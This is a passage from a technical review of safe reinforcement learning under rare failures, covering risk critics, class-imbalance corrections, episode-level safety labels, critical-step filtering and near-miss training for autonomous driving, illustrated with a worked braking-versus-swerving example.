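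The label can also mark a milder, more common event, usually defined by a threshold. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, count a step in a highway simulator as unsafe when the car comes within 0.2 distance units of another vehicle. This turns many near misses into positive examples, but the classifier then predicts close approaches, and the safer action may lead to more of them. Suppose the car comes within a metre of the pedestrian in 40% of cases after braking, because it often stops just short, and in 30% of cases after swerving. The crash risks are still 0.02 for braking and 0.18 for swerving, but a perfect classifier of close approaches would teach the agent to swerve. To correct this, designers would need to know that 5% of close approaches end in a crash after braking and 60% after swerving, and they can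 learn this only from crashes.

### Observed outcomes and recursive targets

The classifier also needs a target, the number its prediction should approach for each state and action. The simplest target is the observed outcome, 1 if the event followed and 0 otherwise. For data from the current policy, this target has the correct average but is noisy. After a swerve, it equals 1 with probability 0.18, so its variance is $0.18 \times 0.82 \approx 0.148$.

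The alternative is to build the target from the critic's own prediction one step later. *Recovery RL* (2020), which uses a risk critic to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over, gives the recursion as

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the state at step $t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor $(1-c_t)$ ends the count at the first failure, which keeps $Q$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. This is temporal difference learning applied to a probability.

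To compare the noise in the two targets, set $\gamma = 1$ and let $Q'$ be the exact risk at the next step. Then

$$Q(1-Q) = \mathrm{Var}(Q') + \mathbb{E}\big[Q'(1-Q')\big].$$

The left side is the variance of the observed outcome, and the variance of the recursive target is only the first term on the right. How much this reduces the variance depends on when chance determines the outcome. Suppose 60% of swerves lead onto a wet patch where the crash risk is 0.30, and the rest are safe. The recursive target is then 0.30 or 0, and its variance is 0.022, about a seventh of the observed outcome's variance. If instead 20% of swerves cause a skid, and nine in ten skids end in a crash, the target is 0.90 or 0. Its variance is then 0.130, only 12% lower than that of the observed outcome.

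The recursive target is biased whenever the later predictions are wrong. If the critic predicts a risk of 0.20 on the wet patch instead of 0.30, the average target for a swerve is 0.12, however many swerves the data contain. This bias is largest early in training. A critic whose predictions start near zero first learns about the last step before a crash. Each round of refitting carries that information one step further back, so it takes about 20 rounds to reach a swerve 20 steps before the crash. Small errors can also accumulate. If imperfect fitting adds one millionth to the prediction at every step, the total over 1,000 steps is 0.001, ten times the crash probability in the running example.

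A discount below 1 limits this accumulation. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses the discount to limit how far back from a failure the signal travels. A failure $k$ steps away counts as $\gamma^k$, so $Q$ is no longer the probability of the event, and actions that only delay a failure look safer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that causes a crash after 10 steps with probability 0.10 gets a value of 0.090. One that causes a crash after 100 steps with probability 0.18 gets 0.066, so the critic ranks the more dangerous action as safer.

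Another advantage of the recursion is that it can use old data. *MESA* (2021) trains its critic on stored transitions and averages the next prediction over the actions that the current policy would choose. The observed outcome of an old episode, by contrast, depends on what the old policy went on to do. The critic's predictions are still unreliable if the stored data don't include the actions that the current policy prefers.

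The rule for choosing the next action determines which policy's risk the critic learns. At the hazard, just before the agent acts, the risk under the current policy is 0.10. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines risk as the probability of entering an unsafe state within $m$ steps if the agent takes the safest later actions, which would give 0.02 here. Bai and colleagues' rule assumes the most dangerous next action and would give 0.18. For an agent that brakes only half the time, the safest-action rule makes the benefit of avoiding the hazard altogether look five times smaller than it is.

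*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic from a yes/no failure signal to deliberately overestimate the probability of failure, with the aim of keeping the true probability below a bound throughout training. Overestimation makes sense for a constraint, but it can bias a policy gradient.

### Correcting for class imbalance

With either target, positive examples are scarce, so a classifier that predicts near-zero risk everywhere has a very low training loss. The two standard remedies are resampling, which drops negative examples or repeats positive ones, and loss weighting, which multiplies the loss on each positive example by a factor $w$.

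Both remedies change what the scores mean. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the event in a given situation equal the overall odds times a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the situation is among positives than among negatives. Resampling by label changes the overall odds but not this ratio. If $\pi$ is the true share of positives, $\pi'$ their share in the training set and $\hat q$ the classifier's score, the true probability $q$ therefore satisfies

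$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\hat q}{1-\hat q}\cdot\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}.$$

If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of events and non-events, but only 1 in 1,000 real examples is an event, its odds must be multiplied by 1/999. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, a score of 0.99 to about 9%, and a score of 0.999 to 50%. Weighting events by $w$ in the loss multiplies the odds by $w$, so dividing by $w$ corrects them.

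The correction does not change the order of the scores, so it does not affect AUC, and designers who only want to rank situations can skip it. It matters for a policy gradient, which depends on the gaps between scores. Suppose designers train on equal numbers of crash and safe episodes from the running example. This multiplies the odds by 9,999, and without the correction the scores at the hazard become 0.995 for braking and 0.9995 for swerving. The gap is 0.0044 instead of 0.16, so the gradient at the hazard shrinks to about 3% of its true size.

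Small differences between low crash probabilities become larger in the uncorrected scores. If an early lane choice raises the crash probability from 0.00010 to 0.00011, the uncorrected score rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The agent would learn that this choice matters five times as much as the choice between braking and swerving, although its true effect on the crash probability is 16,000 times smaller.

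No formula can recover information that resampling has discarded. If a dataset has 100 crashes and 999,900 safe episodes, 900 of which are near misses (the agent met a hazard but did not crash), then keeping the crashes and a random 100 safe episodes leaves an expected 0.09 near misses. Nearly every hazard in the training set then ends in a crash, so the classifier learns that a hazard means a crash whatever the agent does. It is better to keep all the crashes and near misses and drop the episodes without a hazard, which leaves nine negatives per positive. The classifier's risk estimates at the hazard then need no correction, because selecting examples by situation rather than by label does not change the risk in each situation.

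### A three-stage classifier

Bai and colleagues base their classifier on this kind of filtering, for data with more than 10,000 negatives per positive. They argue that repeating positives encourages overfitting, that dropping negatives loses information, and that reweighting can lead to a poor solution when negatives dominate the batches.

The first stage trains a network on pairs of one positive and one negative example to give the positive the higher score. It then removes low-scoring examples from the dataset as easy negatives. The second stage trains a classifier on all the positives and the remaining negatives. The classifier combines features from two branches, one trained on balanced classes and the other on a uniform sample. The third stage fine-tunes the classifier's last layers by Q-learning with a recursive target, using only episodes that ended in the event. Bai and colleagues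 call this dense Q-learning.

The experiments tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a lander has to touch down safely in wind, and in the other, a two-legged walker has to cross stumps and pits. The table shows the share of negatives and the share of positives that the classifier identified correctly after each stage.

| | Lunar lander | Bipedal walker |
|---|---|---|
| Negatives per positive in training data | 12,600 | 15,600 |
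| After filtering: negatives / positives | 95.02% / 99.27% | 79.35% / 87.60% |
| After two-branch classifier | 98.41% / 99.13% | 88.72% / 90.12% |
| AUC at this stage | 0.9612 | 0.6752 |
| After dense Q-learning | 99.06% / 99.18% | 91.66% / 93.09% |
| AUC at this stage | 0.9853 | 0.7163 |

Each stage identified more of the negatives, and the final stage raised AUC on both tasks. But if the test data were as unbalanced as the training data, the final classifier would raise about 120 false alarms for each correct one on the lander task and about 1,400 on the walker task. The AUC figures must also exclude part of the test set, because a classifier that identifies 91.66% of negatives and 93.09% of positives at one threshold has an AUC of at least 0.85, not the reported 0.72. They may cover only the harder examples left after filtering.

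The two tasks also differ in how much prediction they require. In the lander task, a positive example is the step at which the event happens, and the input includes the state at that step, so the classifier mostly has to recognise the event. In the walker task, the classifier has to predict an event that lies ahead, at the last of the nine stretches of terrain in the input. This may explain the weaker results in that task.

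The third stage is risky if the scores will be used as probabilities. It trains only on episodes that end in the event, so a sufficiently flexible model would learn that every action leads to the event. In the running example, the training data would contain 10 crashes after braking and 90 after swerving, with no near misses, and the model would move both predictions towards the same high value. Bai and colleagues fine-tune only the last layers, which limits this effect but does not remove its cause. The two-branch stage mixes two sampling schemes, so no single factor corrects its scores. Designers would have to recalibrate the final classifier on data in which events occur at their natural rate.

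### Labels that cover a whole episode

When human overseers block dangerous actions, their decisions also label individual steps. But a reviewer of recordings often judges only whether a whole run was acceptable, so the training algorithm has to divide one label among hundreds of steps. Recent work does this in several ways, although none of the experiments below involved events as rare as those in the running example.

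Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, split each run into segments and ask an evaluator to mark a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. If $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is safe, the probability that the whole segment is safe is $\prod_t p_t$. Exact training on an unsafe segment would maximise $1 - \prod_t p_t$, but over a long segment the product approaches zero and the gradients vanish or explode. Chirra and colleagues instead maximise $\prod_t (1-p_t)$, which is equivalent to giving every state the label of its segment. The task becomes ordinary classification with noisy labels, in which the only mislabelled states are safe ones that share a segment with an unsafe state.

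The best-fitting prediction for a state is the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments, and the method treats the state as unsafe if that share is below one half. With enough feedback on every state, the method identifies every unsafe state but can also label a safe state unsafe if it appears mostly alongside unsafe ones. The learned cost is therefore at least as high as the true cost, so a policy that meets the safety limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true one.

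This guarantee depends on every state and action being inherently safe or unsafe, an assumption that suits a robot that must stay inside a boundary. In the running example, 18% of swerves and 2% of brakings fall in crash episodes, so before the threshold is applied, the classifier recovers the exact risks and is equivalent to the observed-outcome target. The threshold then labels both actions safe and only the crash itself unsafe, so the signal is as rare as before.

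An automated script served as the evaluator in the experiments. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the trained policies reached roughly 80% or more of the return of the best PPO-Lagrangian run. PPO-Lagrangian is a version of PPO with a safety constraint, and it had access to the true costs. For the simulated robot Walker2d, one label per 1,000-step episode was enough. With about 4,170 labelled episodes, the policy's return was 2,783, compared with 2,947 for PPO-Lagrangian, and 0.05% of steps were violations.

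In tasks with small obstacles, contact was so brief that a label for the whole episode gave little indication of which step was at fault. Chirra and colleagues therefore labelled every step, which for one task meant 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or nearly 8 million labels. They did the same for driving, because the untrained policy was so unsafe that there would have been no safe long segments for comparison.

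They also found that policies became too cautious when the method stored only about two rounds of feedback. They explain that when the classifier underestimates a region's cost, the policy goes there and new feedback corrects the mistake, but when it overestimates the cost, the policy stays away and the mistake persists.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) fits the segment labels directly. A recurrent network processes the run step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that no violation has happened yet. To keep the calculation stable over long runs, the network adds the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, with a floor of −7 on each logarithm. The negative logarithm of a step's factor is its cost. The method doesn't require a definition of the cost or the limit on it.

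This tends to locate the violation rather than its cause. In the running example, the best fit gives braking and swerving factors near 1 and the crash a factor near 0, because any cost on swerving would worsen the predictions for the 82% of swerves that end safely. Low and colleagues found that the inferred costs in their own tasks typically peaked near the moment of violation. A separate critic, trained on these costs, is still needed to identify which earlier action was responsible.

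*TraCeS* was tested on 12 simulated robot tasks in which a violation meant an accumulated cost above 25. With labels every 5 or 20 steps, its average cost stayed below 25 on all 12. A simpler model, trained to learn the costs and the limit directly, exceeded 25 on seven. Results were mixed against the method of Chirra and colleagues, which was given the limit. *TraCeS* earned more reward on the Ant robot (2,885 against 2,221). On Walker2d it earned less (2,211 against 2,798) but used 5,735 labelled runs instead of 15,227.

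Performance was less reliable with poorer labels. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 runs, the average cost on HalfCheetah was 50.8, twice the limit, and varied widely between training runs. With 1,000 labelled runs, flipping 5% of the labels raised the cost on Hopper from 18.0 to 33.9, and flipping 20% raised it to 49.0. The other three robots in that test stayed below the limit with up to 10% of labels flipped.

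Low and colleagues also ran a small test with a human annotator, who labelled whether HalfCheetah fell over within 150 steps. After training on 100 labels, their policies stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs, compared with 15 for Chirra and colleagues' method, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

The method of Gelo and colleagues, redistribution-based cost inference, comes closer to finding the cause. A sequence model predicts from the run so far whether the episode will end in a violation, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction:

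$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1}.$$

The last step also receives any remaining prediction error, so the costs always add up to the episode's label. In the running example, with exact predictions, swerving at the hazard raises the predicted risk from 0.0001 to 0.18, so that step receives a cost of about 0.18. A crash adds the remaining 0.82, and a safe outcome subtracts 0.18. The table compares the costs that each method would ideally assign.

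| Method | Brake | Swerve | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues, before the threshold | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Chirra and colleagues, after the threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low and colleagues | near 0 | near 0 | up to 7 |
| Gelo and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.98 after braking, 0.82 after swerving |

The costs add up to the original label, so every policy keeps the same expected total cost, however poor the sequence model is. For the same reason, an algorithm that sums all the later costs recovers the raw outcome with nearly all its variance, so any benefit has to come from a critic that learns faster when costs arrive earlier. The proof covers only undiscounted sums, but the training discounts future costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving a cost 100 steps earlier multiplies its weight by 2.7.

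Gelo and colleagues trained policies from 5,000 stored episodes on each of two tasks, highway driving and a robot arm that has to avoid a spherical hazard. They compared their method with training on the raw final label and with a two-part classifier of unsafe steps, and reported a roughly fivefold reduction in violations. On the highway task, violations were close approaches as defined above, so the result does not show how many collisions the method prevented. For each method, they tried a range of safety budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so the results describe the best case more than the typical one. The highway policies earned no significantly lower return than policies trained without safety costs ($p = 0.35$), but with five training runs this test could miss a sizeable drop in return.

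The sequence model learns which situations tend to precede a violation, but Gelo and colleagues note that these associations need not be causal. If an agent sounds its horn mainly in danger that the model cannot otherwise detect, the model will assign part of the cost to the horn. They also warn that too many unsafe episodes in the data can make the policy overly cautious.

Two further tests on the highway task corrupted the labels. One moved the recorded moment of violation by up to 15 steps in either direction. The other flipped the labels of 20% of episodes, placing a violation at a random step in the safe ones. Across three training runs per condition, returns stayed stable in both tests, and violation rates changed less than they did for the two alternatives.

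These data came largely from aggressive driving, so most unsafe labels were probably still correct after the flips. But when the event is rare, flipping even a small share of the labels creates more false event labels than true ones. In a million episodes of the running example, flipping 5% of the labels would leave 95 true crash labels and about 50,000 false ones.

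## Training only on the critical moments

An event classifier can also select which steps enter the gradient. With 100 harmless choices per episode, the running example needs about 158 million episodes for an estimate accurate to 10%. If the training algorithm adds up the scores only at hazards, it needs about 1.56 million. This saving does not depend on any predicted risk, because the outcome is still 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

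An ideal filter would keep the steps that contribute most to the gradient. A step's contribution depends on how often the agent reaches that state and on how much the risk differs between the actions available there. Learned critics often get this difference wrong. With accurate estimates of it, an algorithm would not need a filter, because subtracting the mean risk would already remove the steps where the choice doesn't affect the risk. A yes/no label of criticality is a simpler substitute. The classifier only has to recognise states where the choice matters, and the recorded outcomes supply the direction and size of the effect.

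### A theorem about filtering

Liu and Feng gave this idea a formal basis in their 2022 preprint. Let $X$ be the gradient contribution of one piece of training data, such as a step or an episode, and let $\mu$ be its average. They split the data into a critical set $B$, which makes up a share $\rho$ of the total, and a normal set $A$. The filtered estimator replaces $X$ with $X\,\mathbb{1}_B$, which equals $X$ for critical data and 0 for normal data. Their Theorem 1 assumes that normal data contribute zero on average, so $\mathbb{E}[X\,\mathbb{1}_A] = 0$. It has three parts:

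1. The filtered estimator has the same mean as the original.
2. Its variance is no higher.
3. If $X^2$ is also independent of whether the data are critical, its variance is at most $\rho$ times the original.

The first part holds because $\mathbb{E}[X\,\mathbb{1}_B] = \mu - \mathbb{E}[X\,\mathbb{1}_A] = \mu$. For the second, removing data can only lower the mean square, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(X\,\mathbb{1}_B) = \mathbb{E}[X^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] - \mu^2 \le \mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2 = \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

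For the third, independence means that $\mathbb{E}[X^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]$. Since $\rho$ is at most 1,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X\,\mathbb{1}_B) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2 \le \rho\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2\big) = \rho\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

If one item in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

This estimator divides by the total amount of data, including the data it discards. An implementation that averages over only the retained data multiplies the gradient by $1/\rho$. This just changes the step size when safety is the only objective, but if the safety gradient is combined with a reward gradient computed from all the data, crashes get $1/\rho$ times their intended weight. This factor grows as the agent becomes safer.

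### Testing the assumptions

Harmless choices satisfy the first assumption exactly because both actions carry the same risk, so the positive and negative scores cancel on average. For this to hold, the label must depend only on the situation before the agent acts. If it also depends on the action or on what happened next, the scores in the discarded data may not cancel.

The independence assumption is much less realistic. In the running example, about one choice in 100,000 is critical, so by the third part of the theorem, filtering should cut the variance by a factor of 100,000, but the actual factor is 101. A crash follows one in ten choices at a hazard but only one in 10,000 harmless choices, so the average squared contribution is 1,000 times larger at hazards. Filtering out whole episodes without a hazard does not reduce the variance, because these episodes never end in a crash and already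 contribute zero.

The prediction is better when safe trips earn the reward. The table shows how many episodes each convention needs for an estimate accurate to 10%.

| Outcome score | All steps | Hazard steps only | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash 1, safe trip 0 | 158 million | 1.56 million | 101-fold |
| Crash 0, safe trip 1 | 1.56 trillion | 14 million | 111,000-fold |

Under the second convention, almost every episode multiplies the scores of its harmless choices by 1, so squared contributions are about the same size everywhere, as the theorem assumes. But subtracting 1 from every outcome turns the second convention into the first, apart from the sign. This constant baseline alone cuts the 1.56 trillion episodes by a factor of about 9,900, so most of the very large reduction comes from removing noise that the simpler baseline would also remove.

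Liu and Feng defend the independence assumption for early training, when a randomly initialised network produces gradients that are about equally noisy everywhere. This is plausible for an algorithm that uses an untrained critic, since the critic's errors add noise to critical and normal steps alike. The assumption becomes less accurate as the critic improves.

### Choices that prevent the hazard

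In an extended version of the example, the agent also chooses its speed at the start of each trip. It drives fast half the time, and fast driving doubles the hazard rate from 1 in 1,500 episodes to 1 in 750, so the average is still 1 in 1,000. Raising a separate parameter makes slow driving more likely. The gradient of the crash probability with respect to this parameter is about −0.0000167, which is 42% of the size of the braking gradient.

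A filter that keeps only hazard steps deletes this gradient. The agent learns to brake for pedestrians but not to meet fewer of them. Always braking lowers the crash probability from 0.0001 to 0.00002, and driving slowly as well would lower it to 0.0000133. If the training algorithm also rewards short trips and applies that reward at every step, nothing opposes fast driving, so the agent always drives fast. Its crash probability is then 0.0000267, twice the 0.0000133 it could achieve.

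A rule based on immediate danger misses the choice of speed because speed has a tiny effect on any one trip. Driving fast raises the crash probability by 0.000067, while swerving at a hazard raises it by 0.16, or 2,400 times as much. But the agent chooses a speed on every trip and meets a hazard on only one trip in 1,000, so the choice between braking and swerving contributes only 2.4 times as much to the gradient as the choice of speed.

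Lowering the threshold for criticality does not guarantee in practice that the bias will be small. Suppose the filter discards 100 choices per episode, all governed by the braking parameter and each made with probability 0.5. If their small effects all have the same sign, each choice must change the crash probability by less than 0.00000016 to keep the total bias below 10% of the braking gradient. Designers would need billions of episodes to verify this limit from crash counts.

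A better remedy is to train early choices on a second signal that treats the hazard, rather than the crash, as the event. Hazards are ten times as common as crashes, so estimating the speed gradient to within 10% takes about 900,000 episodes instead of 9 million. Multiplying the hazard gradient by the average crash risk per hazard, 0.10, gives the gradient of the crash probability. This works as long as speed affects only how often hazards arise. If fast driving also makes each hazard more dangerous, the signal misses that part of the effect.

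Liu and Feng recommend removing the early part of a crash trajectory, before it becomes safety-critical, because they say it may contain no information about the gradient. In the example, that early part contains the speed choice. They discuss making critical events rarer as a separate approach, for which they suggest roadside sensors and communication between vehicles and infrastructure.

### Dense deep reinforcement learning

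*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied the filter to safety testing. Human drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so measuring a similar crash rate in ordinary traffic takes a very large number of trips. The study trained the surrounding traffic, called background vehicles, to challenge the car under test. The tested car did not learn, and a crash counted as a success for the policy controlling the background vehicles.

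The method, dense deep reinforcement learning, edits the decision process before training:

1. At each time step of 0.1 seconds, a criticality measure estimates the probability that the car will crash within a short horizon, such as one second. It is an outer approximation, meant to include too many states rather than too few.
2. The algorithm discards the states that this measure rates as uncritical. If an episode has no critical states, the whole episode goes.
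3. The algorithm links each remaining state directly to the next critical one, and the final reward passes back along this shorter chain.
4. PPO trains the network on the edited episodes.

The third step helps the critic as well as the gradient estimate. In one crash that the method generated, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake. After 28 uncritical steps, another vehicle changed lanes and caused the crash. When PPO evaluates an action, it multiplies the weight of later changes in the critic's predictions by $\lambda$ per step. With $\lambda = 0.95$, for example, the second manoeuvre would have 23% weight in evaluating the first in the original episode, and 95% in the edited one, which omits the uncritical steps.

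Feng and colleagues define a state as uncritical if every action there has the same expected value, and prove a version of Theorem 1 for this case. The speed choice in the running example is critical under this definition, but the one-second measure would presumably discard it, so the theorem would no longer guarantee an unbiased gradient. Feng and colleagues also allow other safety metrics, as long as the states they select include all the critical ones. Missing a critical state biases the gradient, but keeping harmless ones only adds noise. If the filter in the running example also kept 10 of the 100 harmless choices, training would need about 17 million episodes instead of 1.56 million.

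To isolate the effect of the filter, Feng and colleagues trained PPO with and without it to cause as many crashes as possible on a 400-metre stretch of three-lane highway. The network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The filter removed 80.5% of episodes and 99.3% of steps. With it, the reward and the crash rate rose during training, while ordinary PPO never improved. They infer from the theorem that the filter removed about 99.3% of the gradient variance. That estimate depends on the independence assumption, so the difference between the two runs is better evidence that the filter helped.

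The task was simpler in the actual testing environment. The criticality measure selected one background vehicle and one adversarial manoeuvre, and the network set only the probability that the vehicle would perform it. All other vehicles drove naturally, and importance weights corrected for the artificial traffic's effect on the crash rate. The table shows the results for three-lane highways. Each test was one trip, and testing continued until the estimated crash rate was accurate to within 30%.

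| Trip length | Episodes discarded in training | Steps discarded in training | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 91.73% | 99.70% | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 79.85% | 99.81% | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 58.92% | 99.74% | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km | 8.83% | 99.76% | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

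When each episode is a 25-km trip, nearly every one contains a critical moment, so discarding the episodes without one removes little data. The method therefore discards individual non-critical steps, which still removes over 99% of the data.

The study also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running open-source driving software, on two closed tracks in Michigan. The car drove among virtual vehicles whose positions it received by radio. Reaching the same accuracy took 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban track, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic. These results account for the upper end of the reported speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used simplified models of other drivers' behavior, because the full models would still have required around 10,000 loops. The simulations with the full models gave speed-ups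 of about 1,000 to 2,300 times and are therefore a better guide to the method's usual benefit.

These speed-ups are for the whole testing system, which includes importance sampling and a hand-designed choice of manoeuvre. The filter made the training feasible, but it does not save simulation time, because the simulator still has to run through the uncritical steps. Each training iteration collected 60,000 steps. If all of these were critical, an iteration on the 25-km trips would have required about 25 million simulated steps.

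Bias from the filter also matters less when testing a car than when training one. If the background vehicles never learn an early move that sets up a crash, the test becomes less efficient, but the importance weights keep the crash estimate correct on average as long as natural traffic can still produce that move. When the same filter is used to train the car, no later weighting corrects the policy, so a car that never learned to slow down will drive too fast on the road.

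### Training the car on crashes and near misses

Feng and colleagues left training the car itself for future work. *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, addressed that problem. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, training on both crashes and near misses improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's urban test track. Henry Liu, who led the research, said near misses were a thousand times as frequent as crashes in simulated testing.

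Liu compares the problem to a seesaw, because when developers find a failure and train the system on variations of it, another side of the same problem or a new problem appears. Developers tend to respond by adding more crash data. Liu argues that near misses are at least as useful because they record situations the vehicle handled successfully.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because the university's announcement gives no starting crash rate, number of track runs or result for training on crashes alone, and a photo caption describes the improvement as "up to 90%". The announcement supports the claim that the combined training helped, but gives little evidence of how much of the improvement came from near misses. The team published the software for *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles* in July 2024, so other researchers can examine the method.

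The idea itself goes back to Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, which warned that the critical set should include near misses as well as crashes. How much the near misses contribute depends on the baseline. Suppose the algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$ from the crash indicator $I$ at each hazard. If $G = \mathbb{E}[I \cdot \text{score}]$ is the correct gradient at the hazard, it splits into

$$G = \underbrace{(1-b)\,G}_{\text{crashes}} + \underbrace{b\,G}_{\text{near misses}}.$$

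The second term follows because scores average to zero, so the average of the score over near misses, counting crashes as zero, is $-G$. Near misses therefore contribute a fraction $b$ of the gradient. That fraction is zero if the algorithm uses the raw crash label, and 10% in the running example if it subtracts the mean risk. If near misses outnumber crashes by a thousand to one, the mean risk at a critical moment is about 0.001, so near misses contribute only about a thousandth of the gradient when the algorithm subtracts it.

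Near misses probably help most by training the critic. Without them, the critic predicts a risk of 1 at every hazard, so subtracting its prediction from an outcome of 1 leaves zero and the gradient vanishes. Near misses may also reduce the seesaw effect by keeping responses that already work in the training data, so that correcting one failure is less likely to damage behaviour elsewhere.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes a similar case for crash prediction. SHRP2, a large study of everyday driving, recorded only hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes. The paper proposes adding near-crashes to the training data when a model's estimated crash probability exceeds a threshold. It argues that this increases the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data can be used to estimate an unknown quantity.

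This selection can bias the training data if the estimated crash probability depends on the agent's action. In the running example, a million episodes contain 500 cases of braking at a hazard, with 10 crashes, and 500 of swerving, with 90 crashes. Suppose the designers keep every crash and every near miss with an estimated risk above 0.10. They keep all 410 near misses after swerving, where the risk is 0.18, and discard all 490 after braking, where it is 0.02. In the selected data, swerving leads to a crash 18% of the time and braking 100% of the time, so an agent trained using a classifier fitted to these data would learn to swerve. Selecting by the risk estimated before the agent acts avoids this.

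Designers can also generate near misses deliberately. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) trains the car and a background vehicle in alternation. The two have slightly different abilities, an idea taken from educational psychology, and severe collisions mark the limit of what the car can handle. The background vehicle learns to create near misses, which the framework scores by severity, and the car then learns to escape them. As the car improves, the attacks can become harder, so training continues to produce useful episodes even as natural crashes become rare. However, the frequency of near misses in training depends on the background vehicle's behavior, so it does not show how often these dangers arise on real roads.

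### Comparing measures of criticality

Recorded driving often contains few or no crashes, so designers need other signs that a moment is important. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's proposal to look for moments when the automated system would have acted differently from the human driver. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compares six ways of scoring recorded data, none of which uses a crash label.

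The scores came from three methods. The first used hand-written rules to rate danger and complexity from signs such as sudden changes in acceleration, converging vehicles and closeness to the edge of the road. The second measured disagreement among five simple models that Guillen-Perez had trained to imitate the recorded drivers, each on a different 80% of the data. The third measured how rare the driver's action was, so emergency braking scored high and driving straight scored low. Each method had one version that scored single time steps and another that scored whole scenarios.

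Each score set how often training sampled a piece of data. Guillen-Perez trained six agents, one with each score, and a seventh with uniform sampling. All seven used conservative Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions from stored data and lowers the estimates for actions that the data do not support. Guillen-Perez trained them on more than 100,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested them in simulation on 1,000 others.

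All six scores improved on uniform sampling. Model disagreement gave the largest safety gain, reducing the collision rate from 16.0% to 5.5%. With 1,000 test scenarios, that difference is far too large to be chance variation in the test set. But there was only one agent for each score, so smaller differences between the scores could come from randomness in training. A collision rate of 5.5% is also very high for real driving, and the ranking of the scores could change when failures are much rarer.

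Scoring single steps worked better than scoring whole scenarios for quick reactions, but worse for long-horizon planning. This fits the speed example, since giving extra weight to a whole scenario also keeps the choices made before the danger appeared in training. Weighted sampling is also less drastic than a strict filter, because an early choice with a tenth of the normal weight still has some influence on training.

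The rarity score carries a different risk because it depends on the action. The agents in this experiment learned partly by imitating the recorded drivers. Suppose drivers brake hard in 1 of 100 similar situations, and the score gives hard braking 20 times the weight of other actions. An agent trained only to imitate the weighted data would brake hard in about 17% of those situations. That may prevent some collisions, but it would misrepresent how the drivers behaved and could cause rear-end collisions.

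### Separating recoverable states from lost ones

Just before a crash, a state can also be dangerous without being critical. Once a collision is unavoidable, the predicted risk is 1, but no action changes it, so the state is not critical under Feng and colleagues' definition. A rule based on predicted risk still keeps such states. In the running example, if each crash follows ten further choices that can no longer prevent it, keeping those states raises the number of episodes needed from 1.56 million to about 17 million.

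In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) address this by replacing the yes/no label with three classes. The *feasible* set contains states from which the existing policy stays safe indefinitely. The *recoverable* set contains states from which the existing policy would eventually fail but a different policy could safely return the car to the feasible set. No policy can safely return the car from the remaining states. Guan and Li argue that training on whole hazardous scenarios mixes all three classes, so updates can damage behaviour that was already safe.

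Their method leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a correction that operates only in recoverable states:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s).$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the original action, $\delta(s)$ is a learned correction, and $g(s)$ is a gate that equals 1 in recoverable states and 0 elsewhere. One network estimates whether a state is feasible, and another estimates whether and how quickly the car can return to the feasible set. Training alternates between improving the second estimate and the correction. Once the car is back in the feasible set, the gate returns to 0 and the original policy acts without correction.

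In simulations on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded urban driving, the method reduced safety incidents by 48% while largely preserving the original driving performance. Guan and Li also prove a safety guarantee, but it assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, and that every disturbance leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable state. The working system uses neural networks to estimate which states are feasible and which are recoverable, so estimation errors can make the gate open too late or not at all.

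This finer classification still does not teach the agent to avoid hazards in the running example. A fast car on an empty road can remain in the feasible set until a pedestrian steps out, so the gate stays closed and the car keeps its speed. High speed also leaves less time to respond, so the car may be unable to recover from a disturbance it could have handled at a lower speed.

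## Sampling the rare event more often

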